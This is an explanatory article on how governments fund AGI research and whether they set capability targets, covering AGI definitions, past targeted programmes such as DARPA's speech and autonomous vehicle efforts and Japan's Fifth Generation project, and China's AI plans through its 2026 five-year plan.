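# Government funding of AGI research and the use of capability targets

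## What counts as funding AGI research, and what counts as a capability target?

Governments have paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s. They fund it through university grants, government laboratories, public supercomputers, defence contracts and, increasingly, loans to companies and shares in them. Some of the largest private developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Governments name that aim less often, and few set a capability target, which is a level of performance that publicly funded systems are meant to reach, usually by a given date. Identifying the governments that have one requires deciding which spending counts as AGI research and which official statements count as targets.

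### AGI, superintelligence and the missing test

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, in an article on military technologies. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists, using it more loosely to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every domain, but the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since 29 September 2026. The usual Chinese policy term is hard to translate because it can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

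Even in English, sources draw the line between AGI and superintelligence in different places. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of competing definitions, one of which requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, a level most researchers would call superintelligence.

There is no agreed test for what counts as funding AGI research or as a capability target. Even whether AGI already exists is disputed. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that, by reasonable standards, it does (the passage is reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the claim works only by redefining what AGI has historically meant.

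Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on levels of capability, a psychometric profile or the efficiency of learning new skills did not. Economic definitions gave no clear answer because evidence that the systems replace labour was lacking. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact verdicts deserve less weight than the fact that they differ.

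Forecast dates also vary with the milestone chosen. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Both figures are cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked.

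How to define AGI is a practical problem for anyone writing a budget line. Suppose a finance ministry sets aside a billion to pay the first national laboratory that builds AGI. The laboratory announces success, and an auditor must decide whether to release the money. The payment could be due now or might not be due this century, depending on which respectable definition of AGI the auditor uses.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong financial incentive to define AGI precisely because their contract depended on it, but they tried two ways of determining when it had been achieved and then dropped the condition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces these changes. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically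 valuable work", which is too vague to audit. Press reports in December 2024 described a private agreement under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

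A government would face the same choices, and its ministers would also be tempted to promise AGI in vague terms, because they could later be held to very little. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI draw investment and political attention even though they are nearly impossible to verify in the present. The paper is theoretical and openly hostile to the industry, but its point about verification does not depend on its politics.

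### How public money reaches advanced AI

The instruments differ in who chooses the work and who owns the result. The table shows the usual arrangement, but some laws and contracts depart from it.

| Instrument | Who chooses the work | Who usually owns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Researchers propose projects; expert reviewers rank them and the agency decides | The university or firm that did the work |
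| State institutes | The institute's leadership, within a mission from its ministry | The institute, and so indirectly the state |
| Public computing centres | Users propose projects; an allocation committee grants machine time | Users keep their models and papers; the state or a consortium owns the machines |
| Defence contracts | The defence agency writes the requirement | Often the contractor, with rights of use for the government |
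| State equity | Company management, with the state as one shareholder | The company; the state holds shares |
| State loans | The borrower, within the loan's conditions | The borrower; the state holds a claim to repayment |
| Tax relief | The company alone | The company |
| Procurement | The buying agency specifies a product or service | The vendor; the agency gets a licence to use it |
| Prizes | The organiser sets the task; entrants choose the method | Usually the entrants, though some rules oblige them to publish |

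Recipients of public research funding can own the results. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small firms keep the patents on inventions made with federal grants, while the government keeps a licence to use them.

Capability targets are far easier to attach to some of these instruments than to others. A prize organiser, a defence agency and a procurement officer all have to write down what the product must do before they pay for it. A research council pays for research whether or not it succeeds, and would fund worse science if it paid only for successes. Tax relief goes to any firm with qualifying costs, whatever the firm builds. A shareholding gives a government some influence, and perhaps a board seat, but the company's directors still set its technical goals. A government that supports AI mainly through tax relief and cheap computing can therefore spend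 heavily without ever being able to specify how good the models should be.

### Why the AGI label is rare and the totals do not compare

Very little of this money is labelled as AGI funding, partly because the same chips, data and learning methods go into both general and specialised systems, and nobody can tell in advance which grant will matter. For example, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, credits National Science Foundation grants in the 1980s for reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, with paving the way for chatbots such as ChatGPT (SCSP, 2024). Budgets are also organised by agency and discipline, so an AGI project will usually be listed under "computer science" or "scientific computing". Officials probably also have little to gain from using a contested term before a legislature.

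The amount of government funding for AGI research depends heavily on what is counted. A narrow count includes only money whose funder names AGI as the aim, which leaves out most of the relevant funding. A wide count adds money for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the computing power used to train them and research on general methods, but it also includes funding for supercomputers that spend much of their time on climate models. Both counts exclude a grant for software that spots crop disease.

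Even one country's spending can be hard to add up. SCSP tried to track five years of US federal funding for AI research and found no standardised, timely or accurate reporting of what Congress had authorised and appropriated. It counted more than 200 research programmes and 40 testbeds across federal departments, and estimated total funding at roughly $3 billion a year as of 2024.

Comparing countries is harder still. In an invented example, a government announces 10 billion for AI over five years. Private partners are to supply 4 billion of that and another 3 billion is loans to companies, which leaves 3 billion in grants, or 600 million a year. A neighbouring country reports 1 billion in grants for this year alone. Its headline figure is a tenth the size, but it gives out more in grants that year. Real totals also differ in what they include. Some count chip factories and power stations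 as AI, and some leave out regional governments. Defence budgets are partly secret, and tax relief often appears in no spending table because it is money the state never collected.

### Targets, thresholds and monitoring

Official documents are full of numbers about AI, and most of them are not capability targets.

An input target sets how much money, or how many chips or researchers, will go into research. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed raising federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year. SCSP, which supports the figure, describes it as a spending goal and "not a strategic end", and notes that it mirrors federal spending on biomedical research. Congress could have approved the full amount without anyone promising what the resulting systems would do.

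Diffusion targets concern use, such as the share of firms or devices that run AI. A country can meet one entirely with imported models.

A parity target is a capability target whose level is set relative to the best existing systems, for example at 90% of the leading model's score. Because the level changes with the leading systems, a laboratory can improve a great deal and still miss the target, or meet it without improving if its rivals do badly.

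Capability thresholds most resemble targets, but nobody is asked to reach them. A threshold is a level of capability or of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP) that triggers a duty or a safeguard. Sarma and colleagues propose something similar for planners. They say governments should revise any plan that assumes AGI will arrive slowly if AI systems come to complete multiweek software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research. A science ministry could make the second level a target by adopting it as the goal of a funding programme, and reaching it would then count as success instead of a reason to revise plans.

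Capability monitoring means measuring capabilities regularly without committing to reach a particular level. One example is the capability indicators of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### A four-part test

A sentence in a government document is a real capability target if it supplies four things:

1. a measurable quantity that describes what the systems can do;
2. a level of that quantity;
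3. a date;
4. money or responsibility that depends on the result.

President Kennedy's Moon goal counts as a capability target, and it is a simple test case because it is not about AI. In May 1961 he asked Congress to commit the United States to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the Earth" before the decade was out. The quantity is crewed landings with a safe return, which anyone could verify, the level is one, and the date is the end of 1969. He asked for $531 million in the first year and estimated a further $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five. The goal meets the fourth part of the definition least clearly, since NASA received its money before the landing rather than after it. But NASA alone was responsible for the goal, and it had to return to Congress each year for the next instalment.

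"Become a world leader in AI by 2030" is an invented example of a very common type of goal. It has a date but lacks the other three parts of a capability target. It names no quantity, so a ministry could later point to patents, start-ups, published papers or a good model, whichever had gone best. "A world leader" doesn't set a level, because several countries can claim the title at once, and even a country in eighth place might. Missing the goal has no consequence for any budget or official. A version with all four parts would be "By December 2030 a model trained at the national computing centre will solve 80% of a sealed set of problems held by an independent institute, and the centre's second round of funding depends on it".

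A goal can count as a capability target without being a wise one. Sarma and colleagues report that within two years of a leading benchmark's release, the top AI models often score so high that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data. A five-year target on a public benchmark could easily be trivial by the time it falls due.

### Grading AGI by levels

A ministry setting a capability target might hope to take its measure from researchers. The best-known early attempt at one is *Position: Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), which grades systems on performance and generality. A "Competent AGI" must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" must reach the 90th percentile. The top level means outperforming all humans, which Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*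 equates with superintelligence. *Levels of AGI* rated the chatbots of September 2023 "Emerging AGI", the first level, but conceded that firm classification would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. It also argues that grades should depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. This matters to public funders because a laboratory can deliver a capability, but deployment also depends on law, employers and customers.

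Other scales followed. Fortune (2024) described a five-tier scale from OpenAI that included AI doing the work of an entire organisation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that DeepMind had treated generality as a yes-or-no property, and proposed five degrees of it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes furthest in defining its levels with numbers. Its second level, for instance, requires a system to keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It also requires assessors to publish a key threshold for the higher levels before each audit period begins, a rule any funder would want.

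*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the kind of measure a budget writer would most like to have, a single score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth ten points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none in storing long-term memories.

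The total score depends on how the domain scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, and proposes a family of averages that penalise imbalance to increasing degrees. With the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-5 therefore falls from 57% to 0%. GPT-4 also scores 0%, so the measure shows no progress over the two years between them. A ministry that wrote "80% by 2030" into law would also have to specify the averaging rule, since that would largely determine what the target required.

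In a later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that no clear framework for measuring this progress exists. They propose testing systems on ten cognitive faculties with unpublished tasks, having an independent party audit the results, and comparing them with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Each system would get a profile across the ten faculties, and "above the human median on all ten" would be a usable level for a target. The weak point is the tests, because Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in what existing benchmarks cover for metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

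## What happened when governments set targets for AI in the past?

In 1971 a group of scientists asked ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (now DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), to fund five years of work on computers that could understand speech. They proposed an unusually exact capability target, and ARPA agreed and set up the Speech Understanding Research programme. The researchers met the target, but ARPA then refused to fund the next stage.

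### A thousand words with under 10% error

Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives the programme's goals. Within five years, a system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words on one restricted task. It had to get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. These goals were ambitious because almost nobody had experience with such systems, but the scientists also allowed easy conditions. KubeDojo's web history *The DARPA SUR Program* lists a quiet room, an artificial syntax and cooperative speakers of General American English. Histories usually put the programme's cost at about $15 million.

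Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University met the target by first building systems it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I, from 1972, got 69% of sentences wrong over a wide range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, put all its information about sounds, words and grammar into one network and searched every path through it. It got 51% wrong but ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I. Harpy, which the group first demonstrated in September 1976, combined the best features of both.

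Harpy's builders compiled the permitted sentences and the pronunciations of their words into a single network in advance. Harpy recognised a sentence by finding the path through this network that best matched the sound. It compared each short segment of speech with stored templates of the speaker's own sounds, keeping only the best path so far and those that scored close to it. This technique, called beam search, limited the number of paths Harpy had to consider. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, Harpy made 5% semantic errors and needed roughly a tenth of the computation the target allowed. Reddy calls the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

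However, the target fixed the size of the vocabulary but not the difficulty of the grammar, and the grammar mattered a great deal. Harpy could recognise only sentences that its builders had already put in the network. Carnegie Mellon's other late system, Hearsay-II, had a semantic error rate of 16% on the same vocabulary with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one. (Reddy nonetheless describes the accuracy of Harpy and Hearsay-II as similar.) Harpy also relied on templates made for a particular speaker. When the group tested it on spoken digits, the word error rate rose from 2% to 7% without speaker-specific templates, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

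Accounts differ on why ARPA refused to pay for a second five years. Its budget was tight, and its managers wanted something a pilot or commander could use. Harpy usually took longer to process a sentence than the speaker took to say it, and it could not recognize sentences outside its grammar. Some critics also thought it had avoided the problem of understanding language by searching very efficiently. Harpy had still met the target the scientists set, but ARPA had not committed to doing anything if they succeeded.

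ARPA did not fund speech recognition research on a large scale again until 1984. By then the statistical model behind Dragon was becoming the standard approach, and it remained so for decades, so ARPA's earlier refusal is poor evidence that the research had failed.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, and computer manufacturers lent staff to its central institute, ICOT. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the workforce at around 100 young engineers.

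ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains that the planners based the project on a belief that future computers would mainly draw logical conclusions from stores of knowledge. They therefore chose to write programs as logical statements and to build machines with many processors that could work through those statements in parallel. So they measured speed in logical inferences per second. One inference is a single step of deduction, such as concluding that an animal is a mammal from the facts that it is a whale and that all whales are mammals. By the usual account, the planners aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second, and the finished machines reached about 150 million, near the bottom of that range.

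ICOT also had working software in 1992, including an operating system for parallel machines, an automatic theorem prover and a legal reasoning system. It called its prototype, which used about 1,000 processors in total, the most powerful symbol processor in the world, but the supporting evidence was weaker than that claim. ICOT reported that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. This shows that the parallel design worked, but not that the machine was worth buying instead of an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers were getting faster every year.

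The public had heard of much grander aims in early presentations of the project, which raised the possibility of machines that would reason with general knowledge and converse in everyday language. The project never delivered such machines, and in its 1992 overview ICOT still listed natural language processing as a future application of its technology. In *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results*, Kurozumi (1991) emphasised the objectives of parallel processing and inference, the parts the engineers had largely built.

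ICOT's planning method made this kind of narrowing easy. ICOT divided the project into three stages, planned each stage in detail at the end of the previous one, and tied the budget to what the researchers had achieved. This is a sensible way to run frontier research, but it meant that the people who wrote the goals for the final stage already had a good idea of what they could finish.

After 1992 the special hardware mattered less than the software. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes a two-year extension in which engineers built a new programming environment for the project's language on standard Unix computers. ICOT closed in March 1995, according to *The Japanese Threat*, another web history, by KubeDojo. The manufacturers, who had lent their engineers for a decade, did not turn the inference machines into a successful product line.

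### Strategic Computing and its autonomous vehicle

Japan's announcement alarmed Washington, and in October 1983 DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), gave the goal as "a broad line of machine intelligence technology", which could describe almost any outcome. It estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million in the summary and about $500 million in a later chapter. DARPA spent roughly $1 billion over the full decade.

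The more specific goals came from three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA expected the demands of these applications to "pull" the underlying research, so it wanted speech recognition to progress from 100 words for a known speaker in a noisy cockpit in 1986 to 10,000 words for any speaker in 1992. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* likewise finds that officials set many of the original benchmarks with these applications in mind. The speech objectives specified vocabulary, grammar and noise but no error rate, so they were a looser target than the one from 1971.

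The vehicle had the most visible schedule. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), it was supposed to drive on roads at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, and off-road at up to 5 km/h starting in 1987. On roads, it averaged 3 km/h over a kilometre in 1985, and reached 10 km/h in 1986 and 20 km/h in 1987. Off-road, it drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h, close to the schedule, and completed about three-quarters of its runs.

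The planners had little basis for those speeds. In one section of the plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second, and in a later section it put the long-range requirement at a trillion operations. The best machines of the day managed 30 million to 40 million instructions. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how the programme's managers chose the milestones. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule was reasonable, thought their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and they and Kelly compromised on dates that he found too easy and they found too hard.

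DARPA then tightened the schedule in late 1984 by adding a demonstration for the following May, possibly to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company building the vehicle, could not risk experimental technology at such short notice, so it bought most of the components off the shelf. Many of the researchers who were supposed to supply it with new methods did not yet have contracts. MIT received its contract for vision software in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public run.

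The May demonstration met its goals. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in under 18 minutes, steering by sight for 870 of them (the rules let it drive without vision for up to a quarter of the distance). DARPA claimed this was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. But the engineers were finding vision much harder than they had expected. The system worked differently from one day to the next, and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac could confuse it. One method of finding the road assumed that the ground was flat. Its successor could handle hills but not curves, and a later version that could handle curves ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

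Martin Marietta always had a demonstration approaching, so it concentrated on the abilities that the next milestone required. Roland and Shiman report that one subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so the company could not even test it in a car park. The vehicle was also meant to be a test bed where researchers across the country could try out their software, but the schedule prevented this. The staff ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration and had little time to set up experiments that might not help them pass. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had foreseen this problem and funded a separate, smaller vehicle at Carnegie Mellon.

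There is still a reasonable case for the demonstrations, because they forced vision research out of the laboratory. The National Research Council credits the off-road trials with changing how researchers thought about obstacles. A laser scanner may register a dense bush as an obstacle even though a vehicle can push through it, while a steep slope can be as dangerous as a rock. A less demanding programme might have taken years longer to discover these problems. The recorded speeds are less impressive, because the organisers chose cross-country routes without obstacles too small for the sensors to detect.

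Speed was also a poor measure of what DARPA wanted. A team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich reached 100 km/h in the same decade by staying on the autobahn, where simple detectors could follow the road edge. Its vehicle had no obstacle detection, and puddles and shadows could confuse it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon passed 80 km/h in 1991 with ALVINN, a neural network trained to steer using examples of a person driving. That was about a year after DARPA's deadline, and the method came too late for DARPA's own vehicle.

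DARPA's leadership had lost interest by then. Jack Schwartz took over its computing office in November 1987 and doubted that AI would produce the next big advance. He cut AI funding, and in the early 1990s the programme merged into a wider federal effort on high-performance computing.

### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project launched in 2013 with an announced budget of about €1 billion over ten years. It was mainly a neuroscience project, but it also funded computers modelled on the brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, wanted to simulate an entire human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's scientific focus and management, and the next year a mediation committee recommended reforms. The project replaced its leadership and shifted its emphasis to shared infrastructure such as brain atlases, data and computing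 services. It ended in 2023, after spending around €600 million, without having simulated a whole human brain.

It is hard to say how far the project fell short of its original goal, because scientists had never agreed what a simulated brain would have to do. This also meant the project could shift its focus to infrastructure without anyone recording a failed test.

### Narrow targets, broad targets and the timetable

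The view that governments should set narrow targets is probably about half right. The 1971 programme met its narrow target, while the more ambitious projects fell short. With a narrow target, people can at least agree on whether it was met. Anyone who accepted the 1971 specification had to accept that Harpy met it, but nobody could settle in the same way whether Japan had achieved "knowledge information processing".

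But researchers under pressure will put less work into whatever a narrow target leaves out. The speech researchers did this with grammar, and the vehicle researchers did it with roads and terrain unlike the test site. Adding conditions helps, but the people writing the target have to know in advance which ones matter. In 1971 the scientists specified the room, the speakers and the computing budget, but not the grammar, which did the most to limit Harpy's usefulness.

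How often researchers face a test may matter as much as how narrow it is. Carnegie Mellon's speech group had five years before its final deadline, and Reddy thinks the decision to build throwaway systems was perhaps the most important reason for its success. The group could ignore whole parts of the problem in one system to understand another part better. Martin Marietta had about six months between its first two demonstrations and could not risk building a machine that taught its engineers a lot but failed in public. Another difference is that scientists proposed the speech goals themselves, whereas DARPA pushed the vehicle's milestones beyond what researchers thought realistic.

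These comparisons can't establish that any one of these differences caused the results. Recognising speech in a quiet room may have been an easier problem than driving across Colorado, and the scientists who proposed the 1971 goals presumably chose something they thought they could do. The programmes also differed greatly in cost. No one knows what the same researchers would have achieved with the same money and no target, though IBM's speech group was developing similar statistical methods in the 1970s without a government specification. The four well-known projects are also not a fair sample, because people tend to write histories of spectacular programmes and forget modest ones.

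All four programs began before today's general-purpose models existed. Harpy's builders specified every sentence it could accept, and the engineers in Japan and at DARPA relied heavily on hand-written rules. Developers now train one model on huge amounts of data and use it for thousands of tasks, so pursuing a target for one task may produce a system that can do others too. Developers can also forecast some effects of extra training compute before they pay for it, which DARPA could not do for its vehicle. That might make a five-year target less of a guess than it was in 1983, though a ministry would still have to decide which abilities to ask for.

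## Has China's central government set a target for AGI?

China's central government has set numerical targets for AI since 2017, but these cover the size of the AI industry and how widely people use its products. The government came closest to an AGI target in its five-year plan of March 2026, in which a twelve-character clause mentions "exploring" development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Translators disagree about whether that term means AGI.

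### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The table is based on the English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels elsewhere | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
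| 2025 | Some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading; China the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The figures for industry size have levels and dates that a statistician could check. They fail the first part of the four-part test because an industry's size does not show what its systems can do. Chinese firms could reach a trillion yuan by selling face-recognition cameras and translation software, while a laboratory that built a far more capable model and gave it away would add almost nothing to the total.

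The goals for the technology are at least relevant, but "world-leading" is no easier to check than "a world leader in AI". The planners also wanted AI "with autonomous learning ability" to achieve breakthroughs by 2025, but they gave no task or score for judging whether it had. A good recommendation algorithm might already have qualified when they published the plan.

Some readers nonetheless hold that AGI has been a Chinese aim since 2017. Their best evidence is the 2017 plan's research agenda, which has no dates. The planners wanted theories of "blended and enhanced intelligence" whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". They also wanted machine learning that generalises well and brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning. The agenda includes research on "data-driven common AI data models and theories", where "common AI" is probably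 a translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI.

Each of these passages is weaker evidence of an AGI target than it first appears. Blended intelligence means people and machines working together, with "the human in the loop", so the system that should reach human-level intelligence already includes a human. The line on common AI is the last of five topics under the first of eight theories. The English text of the plan also has a long list of "key general technologies", including chips, virtual reality and self-driving ships, but "general" there means that many products share the technology.

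Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* concludes that general AI was not an explicit priority for Chinese policymakers in this period, and that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mention general systems. The text of the 2017 plan supports this conclusion. AGI was at most one research topic among dozens, and the State Council set no date for achieving it and no way to measure it.

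### From the Politburo in 2023 to "AI+" in 2025

Heide dates the change to late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said at a meeting on the economy that China should "attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence" (重视通用人工智能发展; English wording from The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation*, 2023). In the same sentence, it asked for an environment that favours innovation and for attention to preventing risks.

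The sentence has none of the four parts of a capability target. Officials learned from it that the subject now mattered, but they could show that they had taken it seriously in almost any way they liked. In June the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, presented AI as the driver of a new technological revolution and of changes across industry, The Star reported. AI could have those effects without matching human intelligence.

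Two years later Xi Jinping stressed applications even more. On 25 April 2025 he led a Politburo study session on AI, where he set out policy after a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. It was the first such session on AI since 2018, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The headline of the state media's summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, includes the phrase 突出应用导向, roughly "give prominence to applications".

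Xi acknowledged that China had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. He called for researchers to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and for a combined system of hardware and software that China could control itself. He also spoke of seizing the initiative and winning an advantage in AI. This is somewhat like a parity target, since an advantage is relative to competitors, but Xi did not say which systems China should beat or on what measure.

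In August 2025 the State Council set percentage targets for the use of AI applications. Its "AI+" Opinions, a policy document addressed to every province and ministry, cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. According to the English translation of the State Council (2025), the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) is to exceed 70% by 2027, and the "adoption rate" is to exceed 90% by 2030. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses the same term, 应用普及率, for both rates, and the government's own English summary uses "penetration rate" for both.

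Both figures are diffusion targets, because they count use. The rate could pass 90% without any model improving if every new phone in China came with a mediocre assistant and most people tried it. It would hardly move if a Chinese laboratory built a system in 2029 that everyone accepted as AGI, but only a few hundred scientists were allowed to use it.

The 90% figure is loose even as a measure of use. The State Council counts connected cars, phones, computers, robots, household appliances and wearable gadgets as smart devices. When it set the goal, it did not specify whether 90% refers to people, firms or devices sold. Officials who need to report success will have some choice about what to count.

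Lower levels of government are still adopting the goal. Chongqing, a municipality that reports directly to Beijing, adopted its own AI plan in July 2026. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% figure for 2030 and adds an output goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industry. Local officials therefore have definite targets for the spread of AI products and the growth of the industry.

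The State Council also addresses the models' "fundamental capabilities" in one paragraph of the Opinions. It calls for basic research, several technical routes at once, more efficient training and a better system for assessing what models can do. That system would monitor capabilities, but the paragraph sets no target for them.

### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

Five-year plans are among China's most authoritative policy documents, and ministries and provinces base their own plans on them. The National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the fifteenth plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert commentaries.

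In the Chinese text of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), the clause on general AI is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". It is in the part on the digital economy, in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The first half of the same sentence encourages innovation in several other technologies, including agents, robots and models that handle images and sound as well as text.

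The sentences before and after the clause concern the ordinary work of improving models. The earlier ones cover basic theory, better model designs, and cheaper ways to train and run models. In the later ones, the planners call for general-purpose and industry-specific models to be developed side by side, with valuable applications driving the improvements. The section ends with a system for evaluating model capabilities. The newsletter aisafetychina's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing is not relying solely on ever larger models.

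The clause falls well short of being a target under the four-part test. Exploring is an activity, so the clause sets no quantity or level to reach. The plan ends in 2030, but that date does not work as a deadline because exploring has no defined point of completion. The clause also makes no ministry or laboratory responsible for the result.

The plan's verb for AGI, 探索 ("explore"), is a good guide to how firm the commitment is. The plan also uses it for introducing spring and autumn school holidays and for managing the country's finances with a national balance sheet, which are ideas the government would like someone to try. It uses stronger language for chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". AI models are not on that list, although AI comes first in a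 separate list of strategic technologies.

The planners also set numerical targets for energy and telecommunications. By 2030, China is to have more than 100 gigawatts of offshore wind capacity and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. It is also to build 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G.

The lack of a numerical target does not prove that the planners were indifferent to AGI. Planners can set a number for base stations because engineers know how to build them, but nobody could have told them what quantities AGI would require. Fusion power and quantum computing are perhaps fairer comparisons, since they are also uncertain. The planners specified experiments with burning deuterium-tritium plasma for fusion, and a general-purpose machine that tolerates hardware errors for quantum computing. Physicists could disagree about whether a given machine met these goals, but they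 would know what the goals meant. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds no single performance or capacity target for semiconductors either, and he describes modern five-year plans as high-level guidance.

### Why a number would matter

Local officials in China have strong reasons to pursue whatever Beijing measures. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional digitalisation targets and national performance indicators, often without checking whether they had the electricity or whether anyone wanted the computing power. The new plan includes steps to stop this.

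The plan's most important numbers are in a table of 20 main indicators at the front. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, eight are "binding", meaning that the government itself undertakes to meet them. These cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The other twelve are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects firms and households to bring them about with its help.

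None of the plan's 20 indicators measures what AI can do. The three closest are all anticipatory. The plan expects research and development spending across the economy to grow by more than 7% a year, which is an input target. It also expects more than 22 high-value patents per 10,000 people, and growth in core digital industries from 10.5% to 12.5% of GDP. A province could do well on all three without having an advanced AI laboratory.

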